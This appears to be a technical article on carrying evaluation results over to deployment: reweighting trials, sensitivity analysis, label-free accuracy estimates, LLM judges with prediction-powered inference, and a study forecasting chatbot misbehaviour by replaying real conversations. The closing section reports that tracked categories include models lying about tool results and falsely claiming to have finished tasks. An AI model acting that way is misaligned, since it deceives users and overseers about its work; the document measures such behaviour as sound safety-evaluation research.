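The FDA's *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials*, finalised in December 2025, recommends ways to enrol a representative population but doesn't require sponsors to submit a plan.

### Reweighting a finished trial

Once a trial is over, researchers can weight its participants so that the sample resembles the target population. Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, demonstrated this on ACTG 320, an HIV treatment trial that enrolled 1,156 adults in the United States in 1996. Their target was the US population with HIV. They used logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of being in the trial based on personal characteristics, and gave more weight to the kinds of people the trial had under-enrolled. They then compared the two treatments in the weighted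 sample. Their simulations also supported the method.

The probability model does the same job as the domain classifier in an AI test. As a simplified example of what the weights do, suppose 80% of a trial's participants are under 40, but only half of all patients are.

| | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 40 and over | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
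| **Trial mix (80/20)** | 22% | 13.2% | 8.8 points |
| **Patient mix (50/50)** | 25% | 18% | 7 points |

Weighting younger participants by 0.625 and older ones by 2.5 lowers the estimated benefit from 8.8 points to 7, because the drug helps younger people more and the trial had too many of them.

Reweighting doesn't always change the conclusion. A later HIV trial compared a four-drug regimen with a three-drug one. Lu, Cole and colleagues (2019) extended its results to a target population and found no benefit from the fourth drug in either the trial sample or the target. In one analysis, the *hazard ratio* (the event rate under one treatment divided by the rate under the other) was 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.32.

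*Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (Zou, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) extends the findings of the CODIACS trial to two groups of patients in All of Us, a US research database in which more than 80% of participants come from groups that medical research has historically underrepresented. CODIACS randomised 150 patients with persistent depressive symptoms after a heart attack or similar event to a depression care programme or usual care. Because the populations differed so much, Zou and colleagues modelled outcomes and included the probability of trial participation in the model, instead of relying on weights that could become extreme. The estimated benefit was larger in both groups than in the trial. The All of Us patients did not receive the programme as part of the study, so their outcomes can't confirm the larger estimates.

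The choice of dataset to represent the target population can matter more than the choice of estimator. Stewart, Brantner and colleagues (2025), in *Weight a Minute*, simulated a weight-loss treatment for people with type 2 diabetes and weighted the trial to several datasets. One was modelled on a disease registry drawn mostly from cardiology practices, and 58% of its patients had coronary artery disease, compared with 25% in the broader diabetes population used as the reference. However good the method, weighting to the registry gives an estimate for the registry's patients. In the simulation, the error grew as the chosen dataset differed more from the reference population. A shop that weights its test to public chatbot logs would similarly get an estimate for the people in those logs.

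### Conditions for extending a trial

Zou and colleagues list five conditions under which a trial's results extend to people outside it, and credit them to Dahabreh and colleagues, among others. Each condition has a close equivalent for an AI test.

| Condition | In a trial | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded outcome is what the assigned treatment produces | The graded replies come from the system that the claim is about |
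| Comparable arms | Among similar participants, assignment is unrelated to how they would respond | Both systems answer the same questions |
| A chance of either treatment | Every kind of participant could get either one | Neither system skips some kinds of question |
| Comparable people inside and outside | Patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike whether or not they joined | Questions with the same recorded characteristics have the same average loss in the test and in deployment |
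| A chance of taking part | Every kind of patient in the target could have joined | Overlap |

Randomisation secures the second and third conditions. The fourth is usually the weakest, because it requires researchers to have recorded everything relevant about the patients, and the data can't show whether they did. Even if the fifth holds in principle, a small trial may happen to include no patients of a rare kind. Yang and colleagues suggest restricting the analysis to patients similar to some participants, or redefining the target population. In an AI test, this could mean withdrawing the claim about Portuguese questions.

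Being in a trial can also change how people behave. Ross, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population*, studied a trial of two medications for opioid use disorder. Patients have to stop using opioids before starting either one, for up to ten days with naltrexone. In the trial, 72% of patients assigned to naltrexone and 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine started their medication. In another trial, the figures were 47% and 73%. The first trial paid participants for their time and gave them longer and more frequent contact with staff, so Ross and colleagues expect fewer patients to start in ordinary care.

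Their method asks the analyst to specify δ, the adherence rate in the target divided by the rate in the trial. If m is the trial's adherence rate, and R₁ and R₀ are the relapse risks for patients who do and don't start the medication, then for each kind of patient:

risk in target = R₁ × mδ + R₀ × (1 − mδ)

Suppose that, for either medication, 50% of patients who start it relapse, as do 80% of those who never start it. With the trial's adherence, 58.4% of the naltrexone group and 51.8% of the buprenorphine group would relapse. With the other trial's adherence, the risks rise to 65.9% and 58.1%, and the gap between the medications widens from 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points. Weighting for age or drug history would not reveal this change. Ross and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for δ, since the target data contain no adherence figures. A test of a customer support assistant has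 a similar problem if testers always supply the order number when asked, while a third of real customers give up and leave.

### Comparing predictions with observed results

These methods are hard to check because the true treatment effect in the target population is normally unknown. When a project runs the same experiment at many sites, researchers can test the methods by using one site's results and another site's participant characteristics to predict the second site's result, then comparing the prediction with the actual result.

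Jin and colleagues used data from two social-science replication projects to predict each site's results from every other site's, adjusting for participants' characteristics. Many Labs 1 tested 13 findings at 36 sites that volunteered, and the Pipeline project tested 10 hypotheses at laboratories that its leader had chosen because the original findings should hold there. The prediction intervals contained the observed results less often than their stated level, even in the Pipeline project, where the organisers expected small differences. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

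They also mention a more favourable study, in which adjustment gave unbiased predictions on average across sites. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a method can be unbiased overall and still be far off at any one site. All of this evidence comes from social science. Drug effects may vary less between places than reactions to a psychology experiment do, but we can't tell from this evidence whether they do.

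Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, treat the unexplained differences as a further source of uncertainty. They divide the shift into a systematic part, such as a hospital that specialises in older patients, and a random part made up of many small accidents of referral and local practice. Weighting corrects the systematic part. If only the random part is present, the difference between the two sites' averages has this variance:

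variance = (1/n_source + 1/n_target + δ²_dist) × variance of the outcome

The first two terms shrink as the samples grow, but δ²_dist, the strength of the random shift, doesn't. If it were 0.001 for the shop, it would add a margin of about 2.3 points to the 83.5% forecast even if the shop graded a million test questions. The model assumes that the random shift affects inputs and outcomes alike, so researchers can estimate its strength from inputs alone. On three multi-site datasets with known target outcomes, the method had lower average squared error than the weighting methods it was compared with. Where ordinary adjustment gave intervals that were too narrow, the method's intervals were more reliable. The method also assumes that the random shift favours no direction, so it doesn't cover deliberate changes either.

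### Sensitivity to an unmeasured difference

Researchers who can't rule out an unmeasured difference can at least calculate how large it would have to be to matter. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, consider an unrecorded characteristic U that alters the treatment effect. If it alters the effect equally for every kind of patient, then:

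bias = (change in the effect per unit of U) × (difference in the average of U between target and trial, after adjustment)

An unrecorded factor biases an adjusted estimate only if it changes the treatment's effect and its prevalence differs between the trial and the target population. Suppose an adjusted trial estimates that a drug lowers the risk of hospital admission by 6 percentage points, but nobody recorded whether patients had help taking their pills. If the drug lowers the risk by 8 points more for patients with help, and the share with help is 25 percentage points lower in the target population, the estimate is 8 × 0.25 = 2 points too high and the true benefit is 4 points. To eliminate the benefit, the share with help would have to be 75 percentage points lower, which is hard to believe.

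Few people can guess these quantities for a characteristic they haven't measured, so Asiaee and colleagues also express them as shares of variation. They ask how much of the remaining variation in the treatment effect U explains, and how much of the remaining variation in who joined the trial. The product of the two shares has to reach a threshold, the *robustness value*, before U could overturn the conclusion:

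robustness value = Var(S) × (1 − R²) × (B / σ)²

S records whether a person was in the trial or the target sample, and R² is the share of the variation in S that the recorded characteristics explain. B is the bias that would change the conclusion, and σ is the spread of treatment effects among patients with the same recorded characteristics. The analyst calculates the same product for a recorded characteristic. In one of the paper's examples, the robustness value is 0.04 and the product for age is 0.02, so an unmeasured characteristic would need a product twice as large as age's to reverse the result.

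The formula assumes a linear relation between U and the outcome. It also needs σ, which trial data can't determine because each patient gets only one treatment. The validity of the bounds also depends on the limits the analyst assumes. In the paper's simulations, the bias bounds contained the true effect whenever the assumed limit was at least as large as U's real influence, and never otherwise.

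The same multiplication works for an AI test, with the error rate in place of the treatment effect. Suppose the shop didn't record whether customers had several open orders. If the assistant is 20 points less accurate for those customers, whatever they ask about, and their share is 25 percentage points higher in deployment than in the reweighted test, the 83.5% forecast is 5 points too high (20 × 0.25). The shop's launch standard is 80%, so an unrecorded characteristic would have to lower the forecast by more than 3.5 points to change the decision. Leaving language out of the weights moved the estimate by 5.6 points. An unrecorded characteristic with about 63% as much influence as language would be enough to change the decision, so the shop shouldn't be confident that the assistant meets its standard.

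*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* covers the case where researchers recorded a characteristic in the trial but not in the target population. AI evaluators are often in this position, because they can label every test question in detail but may know only the topic and language of live traffic. They can measure how much a characteristic affects accuracy on the test, so they have to guess only how common it is in deployment.

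### Why an effect is easier to carry over than a level

In the drug example, the 22% and 13.2% are *levels*, and the 8.8-point reduction is an *effect*. Ross and colleagues point out that extending an effect requires a weaker condition than extending a level. Researchers have to account only for characteristics that alter the difference between treatments and are distributed differently in the target population. These are a subset of the characteristics that affect the outcome. If smoking doubled the risk but the drug lowered it by the same number of percentage points in smokers and non-smokers, a trial with too few smokers would still give the right reduction.

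A test score measures a level of performance rather than a difference between treatments, so every characteristic that predicts errors and is distributed differently in deployment matters. Steingrimsson and colleagues, who adapted the trial methods to prediction models, based their account on this point. They replace the patient's outcome with the model's loss, and effect modifiers, which change how well a treatment works, with prediction error modifiers. The population weights and the assumptions about who is comparable serve much the same purpose as in a trial, but there are usually more characteristics to measure.

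The difference between two AI systems' scores is an effect, like a treatment effect in a trial, and it can stay the same when a change in the mix of questions moves both scores. In the table, model A is the shop's current assistant, and model B is 3 points more accurate than A on every kind of question. Model C scores 98% on account questions, 80% on billing disputes and 50% on questions in other languages.

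| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test mix | 91% | 94% | 92.9% |
| Deployment mix | 83.5% | 86.5% | 83% |

Model B stays 3 points ahead of A on any mix, although both models' scores fall by 7.5 points in deployment. Model C beats A in the test but loses to it in deployment, because the gap between them depends on the language of the question. Before using an old test to choose between models, the shop should therefore check whether the gap varies by kind of question, even if it doesn't know the deployment mix.

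Whether an effect carries over also depends on whether it is measured as an absolute or a relative difference. Model B's error rate is 3 points lower than A's on both the test mix (6% against 9%) and the deployment mix (13.5% against 16.5%), but the relative reduction falls from a third to 18%. For a drug that halves everyone's risk, the relative reduction would carry over, while the absolute reduction would vary with patients' baseline risk. A team that only has to pick the better model can rely on the difference between the two, but a team that has promised 80% accuracy needs to know the model's actual accuracy in deployment.

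### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

A drug usually stays the same after its trial, apart from changes in dose or formulation, so several trials can add to the evidence about one treatment, and safety reports after approval concern that treatment too. An AI system can change within weeks of its test, as Anthropic's coding assistant did, which violates the consistency condition. But the description of deployment often stays accurate longer than the score, so when the shop updates its assistant, it can run the new version on the same sampled conversations and reuse the weights. A drug company with a new molecule has to enrol new patients.

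AI evaluators also have an advantage over trials because they can give two models the same question. A trial can't observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on the other, which is why trials randomise and why σ is so hard to estimate. Apart from variation between runs, an evaluator sees the difference between the models on every input and can look directly for the kinds of question on which it shrinks or reverses.

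Trial participants, however, are real patients drawn from an existing population, while benchmark authors often write their own questions. A Spanish question written by an employee had no chance of being sampled from the shop's traffic, and it may be clearer than anything a Spanish-speaking customer would send. The shop can give it a weight of 4, but to justify that weight it has to argue that invented and real questions are equally hard.

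An AI system can also change its own target population, because customers ask for more of whatever it handles well. A blood pressure drug, by contrast, has little effect on who has high blood pressure the next month.

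## Estimating accuracy in deployment with few labels or none

A month after launch, the shop has 100,000 replies from the live assistant. They come from the deployment mix, so they need no importance weights, but hardly any have a verified grade. At five minutes a reply, reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to grade them all. The shop could instead estimate accuracy from signals that need no human grading, such as a model's own confidence, or it could have an LLM judge grade every reply and people grade a small sample. The second method is much safer because the shop can use the human grades to measure how far off the judge is.

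### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its *confidence* is the probability of the answer it picks. Suppose the shop uses a small classifier to route messages to departments. It routed 91% of test messages correctly, but nobody has checked its live decisions.

| | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 96% | 93% |
| Share of messages with confidence of at least 0.70 | 91% | 85% |

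The simplest estimate of live accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on live inputs, 93%. That is probably too high, since the classifier was overconfident in the test, where its average confidence was 96% and its accuracy was 91%. Subtracting the 3-point fall in confidence from the test accuracy gives an estimate of 88%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed using a threshold t instead:

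share of test inputs with confidence below t = test error rate

estimated error in deployment = share of deployment inputs with confidence below t

For the router, t is 0.70, because 9% of test messages score below that. In deployment, 15% of messages score below 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 85%.

The table gives some of their results for image and text classifiers. Each figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The third method trains two copies of a model with different random settings and uses the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate.

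| New data | Average confidence | Fall in confidence | Two-copy disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold did best in all four rows, but every method got much worse when the new data contained subgroups missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog.

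A language model assigns probabilities to each successive word or word fragment, so its reply as a whole has no single confidence score. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tried 17 ways to combine these probabilities into one score. They tested nine models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, small by current standards, on ten maths and science benchmarks. The threshold method's median error ranged from about 8 points with the best score to 20 with the worst. A team would need labels to learn which score works for its own model.

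They also trained a small classifier to predict from several such scores whether a reply was correct. When they trained it on one very easy and one very hard benchmark, its average error on the other eight ranged from 3 to 15 points, depending on the model. With two benchmarks of medium difficulty, it ranged from 9 to 19 points. On chat conversations, where the target was an LLM judge's score, the estimates closely followed that score for only four of the nine models, and a model that did well on maths and science didn't always do well on chat.

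The kind of shift also affects how well the probability of a model's answer predicts whether the answer is correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), the score for this prediction on one task was 0.93 after the researchers lengthened the prompts but 0.49 after they reworded the template, although the model's accuracy stayed above 90% in both cases.

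### Straight lines across many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on old and new data and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line on a *probit* scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + b

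Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If a = 1 and b = −0.4, a model with 91% accuracy on the old data would have about 83% on the new data, and one with 95% would have about 89%. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.6% of the variation.

Fitting the line that relates models' accuracy on old data to their accuracy on new data requires labels for the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead fits the line to how often pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Agreement on old and new data often follows nearly the same line as accuracy, so a team can use the fitted line to convert each model's accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new data.

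*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that question-answering language models built on different base models also share one line. For image models, the paper reports that the fitted line's estimates had a relative error of about 2% on one set of new photos, compared with 17% for raw agreement. On artificially corrupted ImageNet photos, the line's error was 14–15%, even after the researchers dropped the corruptions for which agreement correlated poorly.

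The linear relation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data can also disappear. Miller and colleagues found that models for detecting tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data. Part of any such relation exists because better models tend to do better everywhere. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes this effect before correlating language models' results on different shifted test sets. A shop choosing between a few models with similar test scores would probably learn little from the relation.

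Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness when models make the same mistakes. If two assistants both learned the old 30-day return period, they will agree on the wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often 703 pairs of models fail together, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning scored 0.139, almost the same as pairs whose answers differed least (0.141). A measure based on how well the answers compress together did distinguish pairs that fail together more often from those that do so less often, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement between models, measured beyond chance, rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs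 from 2026. Newer models also agreed more with human readers, but much less than with each other.

### Why no label-free method works under every shift

In the test, the shop's assistant approved 16% of refund claims, and after the payment fault it approved 28%. Suppose customers now send more of the messages that the assistant approves, but the right answer to each message is the same as before. In the test, 12 of 24 approvals (50%) and 108 of 126 rejections (85.7%) were correct, so accuracy would now be 0.28 × 50% + 0.72 × 85.7% = 75.7%. Under label shift, the estimate from the same 28% approval rate was lower, at 60%.

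Both figures fit the test results and the live approval rate exactly. More unlabelled messages would make the 28% more precise but wouldn't show which assumption is right. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, unless something restricts how the right answers can change, no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every shift. The threshold method, for example, works only if the share of inputs below t still matches the error rate.

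*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that most of these methods take all their evidence from the model under test, whose biases distort the estimate when inputs shift. Its method also uses evidence from a second, more general model. An LLM judge similarly provides outside evidence, but it makes its own errors.

### How LLM judges go wrong

A judge can pass a fluent reply that states the wrong refund policy, or fail a correct reply because it is short. How often it makes such errors depends on the material. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers that check whether cited evidence supports an answer. They measured each scorer's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a supported answer above an unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best scorer on a dataset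 of short claims reached 0.90 there but only 0.53 on a dataset of long answers. Another scorer reached 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers.

On a new dataset, the scorer with the best average on the other datasets had an AUROC 0.17 lower than the best scorer for that dataset. An LLM judge showed no such drop, but it wasn't the best on every dataset, its results varied, and it cost about 100 times as much. Ding and colleagues conclude that a team should check its grader on its own data. The shop needs human grades for that, and it can use the same grades to correct the judge's average.

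### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large set of automatic grades with a small set of human ones. Suppose an LLM judge passes 88% of the shop's 100,000 replies. Reviewers then grade 500 replies chosen at random:

| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 405 | 35 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 50 |

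The judge was too generous on 35 replies and too harsh on 10, so its pass rate on the sample was 25/500 = 5 points too high. Subtracting this from its pass rate on all the replies gives the corrected estimate:

88% − (35 − 10)/500 = 83%

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which has one part for each set of grades:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + s²/n

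Here p is the judge's pass rate on N replies, and s² is the variance of the difference between judge and human on the n replies that both graded. For the shop, s² = 45/500 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/100,000 + 0.0875/500), or 1.3 points. The 500 human grades alone would also give 83%, but with a standard error of 1.7 points. The shop would need about 800 human grades to reach 1.3 points without the judge, so using the judge saves about 300 human grades.

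Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human grades, so having the judge grade a million replies would barely help. A more accurate judge would help more. With a less accurate judge that was too generous on 80 replies and too harsh on 55, the estimate would still be 83%, but its standard error would be 2.3 points, larger than with no judge.

A refinement called *PPI++* prevents this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

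estimate = human pass rate on sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all replies − judge's pass rate on sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The analyst chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. In the original example, λ is about 0.75, and the estimate using 500 human grades is as precise as one from about 870 human grades without the judge. If the judge's grades are unrelated to the human grades, λ is close to 0.

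Another option, the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, uses the same arithmetic as the label-shift correction for refund claims. The judge passes 405/415 = 97.6% of correct replies and 35/85 = 41.2% of incorrect ones, so the estimated accuracy is (0.88 − 0.412)/(0.976 − 0.412) = 83%. Its standard error is 2.0 points, larger than the error from human grades alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this correction.

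Rogan–Gladen is tempting because a team can measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to several models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this reuse with two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Biology | Maths |
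|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In both subjects, sharing the error rates made the comparison worse than leaving the judge uncorrected. In biology, the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ got the direction right there, but its 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not contain the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting *Youden's J*, the judge's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. It was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, where 0 means that the judge passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, and it would be 0.56 for the shop's judge. The shop should also grade new replies whenever it updates the assistant, because the judge may make different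 errors on them.

The human and automatic grades may also cover different units. Under the shop's target statement, a conversation is correct only if the assistant answered every request in it, but a judge may grade one reply at a time. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to a similar mismatch in search, where people grade documents but the score is for the whole query. For the shop, the simplest solution is to have both the judge and the human reviewers grade whole conversations.

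### Labels from the wrong mix and wrong human grades

The correction assumes that the human-graded replies are a random sample of all the replies. Suppose the judge's errors depend on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Too generous | Too harsh | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1 point |
| Billing disputes | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
| Other languages | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

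In the deployment mix of 50/30/20, the net error averages 5 points, as in the example. But if the shop takes its 500 human grades from replies in the old test mix of 80/15/5, the net error averages 2.3 points and the corrected estimate is 85.7%. Its standard error is 0.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 83.9% to 87.5% and excludes the true 83%. The estimate is too high and looks more precise than the right one because most of the sample is account questions, which the judge grades well.

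Weighting the human-graded replies to the deployment mix can repair this. With the weights from the original test, the correction is again 5 points:

0.625 × 80% × 1 + 2 × 15% × 5 + 4 × 5% × 15 = 5 points

The estimate returns to 83%, but its standard error rises to 2.2 points, because only 25 of the 500 replies are in other languages. The repair also works only if the judge makes the same errors on old and live replies of each kind. Fiedler warns that a mismatch between the labelled replies and the live ones can bias the result without affecting his diagnostics.

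Weighting can't correct errors in the human grades. Suppose reviewers without access to order records wrongly pass 20 of the 500 replies. The method then estimates the reviewers' pass rate, 83%, instead of the true accuracy, 79%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists authority bias and overlooked misinformation among the problems with human grades, and notes that judges trained on such grades inherit their biases. The shop should have a second reviewer, with the order record, regrade a random part of the sample.

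### Choosing which replies to label

Many teams label the cases on which their model is least confident because these are useful for training, but they make a poor sample for estimating accuracy. In the audio experiment by Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues, weighting couldn't remove the bias from choosing only uncertain recordings. The researchers also consider random selection unreliable because its estimates, though right on average, varied widely from one small sample to the next. That variation is a reason to label more cases or to use random selection more efficiently. A confidence interval accounts for random error but not for the bias from choosing uncertain cases.

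*Active* selection avoids that bias by giving each reply i a known chance of selection, π_i, and weighting its result by 1/π_i. The corrected estimate from N replies is then:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all replies − (1/N) Σ (judge_i − human_i) / π_i

The sum covers only the labelled replies, and grades are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Replies should have a higher chance of being labelled where the judge's errors vary more.

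If the shop splits its 500 labels by kind of question, the most precise split is about 117 account questions, 195 billing disputes and 188 questions in other languages. This lowers the standard error from 1.3 points to 1.1, about the same as 1,100 randomly chosen human grades would give without a judge. The shop won't know the judge's error rates at first, so it could label 100 randomly chosen replies and use the results to allocate the other 400. It shouldn't give any reply a zero or near-zero chance of being chosen, because that would bring back the problem of extreme weights.

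### When to buy labels

The choice depends on how close the estimate is to the point at which the decision would change. The shop requires 80% accuracy, and the corrected estimate of 83% has a 95% interval of 80.4% to 85.6%, so the assistant meets the standard. With the 500 human grades alone, the interval would be 79.7% to 86.3%, and the shop would need more labels. If g is the gap between the estimate and the standard, the number of randomly chosen labels that keeps the interval clear of the standard is roughly:

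n = 3.84 × s² / g²

For a gap of 3 points, the shop needs about 375 labels with the judge or about 600 without it. For a gap of 1 point, it needs about 3,500 labels with the judge.

An estimate made without labels has no dependable interval, so in place of one the team should use the largest error the method has made on the team's own past data. If that error is bigger than g, or if the team has never checked the method, it should buy labels. Even a small number of labels is useful. The best threshold score for language models had a median error of about 8 points, and at the shop's accuracy, about 15 randomly chosen human grades would match that on average. Label-free estimates are more useful for deciding which kinds of question to label first.

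However large the gap was before, the shop should also buy labels after any change that could alter the right answers without altering the inputs, such as a new refund policy. Random samples of this size reveal little about very rare failures, which need different methods.

Sometimes a team can't buy labels because the outcome isn't known yet. Leest and colleagues give the example of card fraud, which may be discovered only when a customer disputes the payment. Until then, a team can report one estimate for each plausible assumption, like the 76% and 60% for refund claims, and act on the lower one if a mistake would have serious consequences.

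## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

The shop's 100,000 replies came from an assistant that was already live. A new version has no live replies before its release, but the shop still has customers' conversations with the old one. In *deployment simulation*, a developer takes real past conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the unreleased model, and grades the new reply. The inputs therefore have the same mix as recent deployment.

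OpenAI published the method in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Three of its authors had described a forerunner, called "production evaluations", on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. The method is meant to forecast how often a model will misbehave, for example by lying about what a tool returned, but it could also forecast a support assistant's accuracy.

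### The five steps

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the *prefix*, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
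4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have an LLM judge label the replies. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The notation X → Y means that model X replies to prefixes from model Y's conversations. The rate of some misbehaviour in those replies is r(X → Y), and its rate once X is live is r(X). The method uses r(X → Y) to estimate r(X). These rates are per reply, not per conversation, because the first step samples messages.

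Most safety tests before release can't be used to forecast how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Their prompts are deliberately hard, so a model that fails 9% of them might fail one ordinary request in a thousand or one in a million.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. They tracked 20 categories, eleven of which were content that OpenAI doesn't allow or handles as sensitive, such as harassment and the encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of deception or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

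The replayed conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and any use by OpenAI employees or through ChatGPT Enterprise, the API or Codex. The results therefore provide little evidence about business use or questions on uploaded documents.

Most of the categories are rare. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 appears about 20 times in a sample of 200,000 replies, so the 95% margin of error from chance alone is about 44% of the rate in either direction.

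The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The second, which covers only nine categories, scores the new model on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests that earlier models handled badly. It then converts that score into a predicted rate, based on how scores and live rates were related for earlier models.

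To score a forecast p against K cases in N live replies, the study uses the binomial negative log-likelihood:

loss = −[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N

A lower loss is better, and a forecast near zero for something that turns out to be fairly common gets a heavy penalty.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so the new forecasts were made without knowing the outcome. The team then found two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation: an error in the calculation for the hard prompts and a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2.

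| Forecasts | Better than previous rates | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Here p is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better. Williams and colleagues say the last figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the forecasts in the first row, which didn't clearly beat either alternative.

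### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation did best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the nine categories that the hard prompts cover, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. For example, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

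Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the prompts about extremism, so the score stayed at zero while the live rate changed. Counting these ties as misses is fair, because the test should have detected the change. Without extremism, though, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the hard prompts on 7 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing for both.

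The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the live rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour forecast at 10 per 100,000 would typically occur at about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

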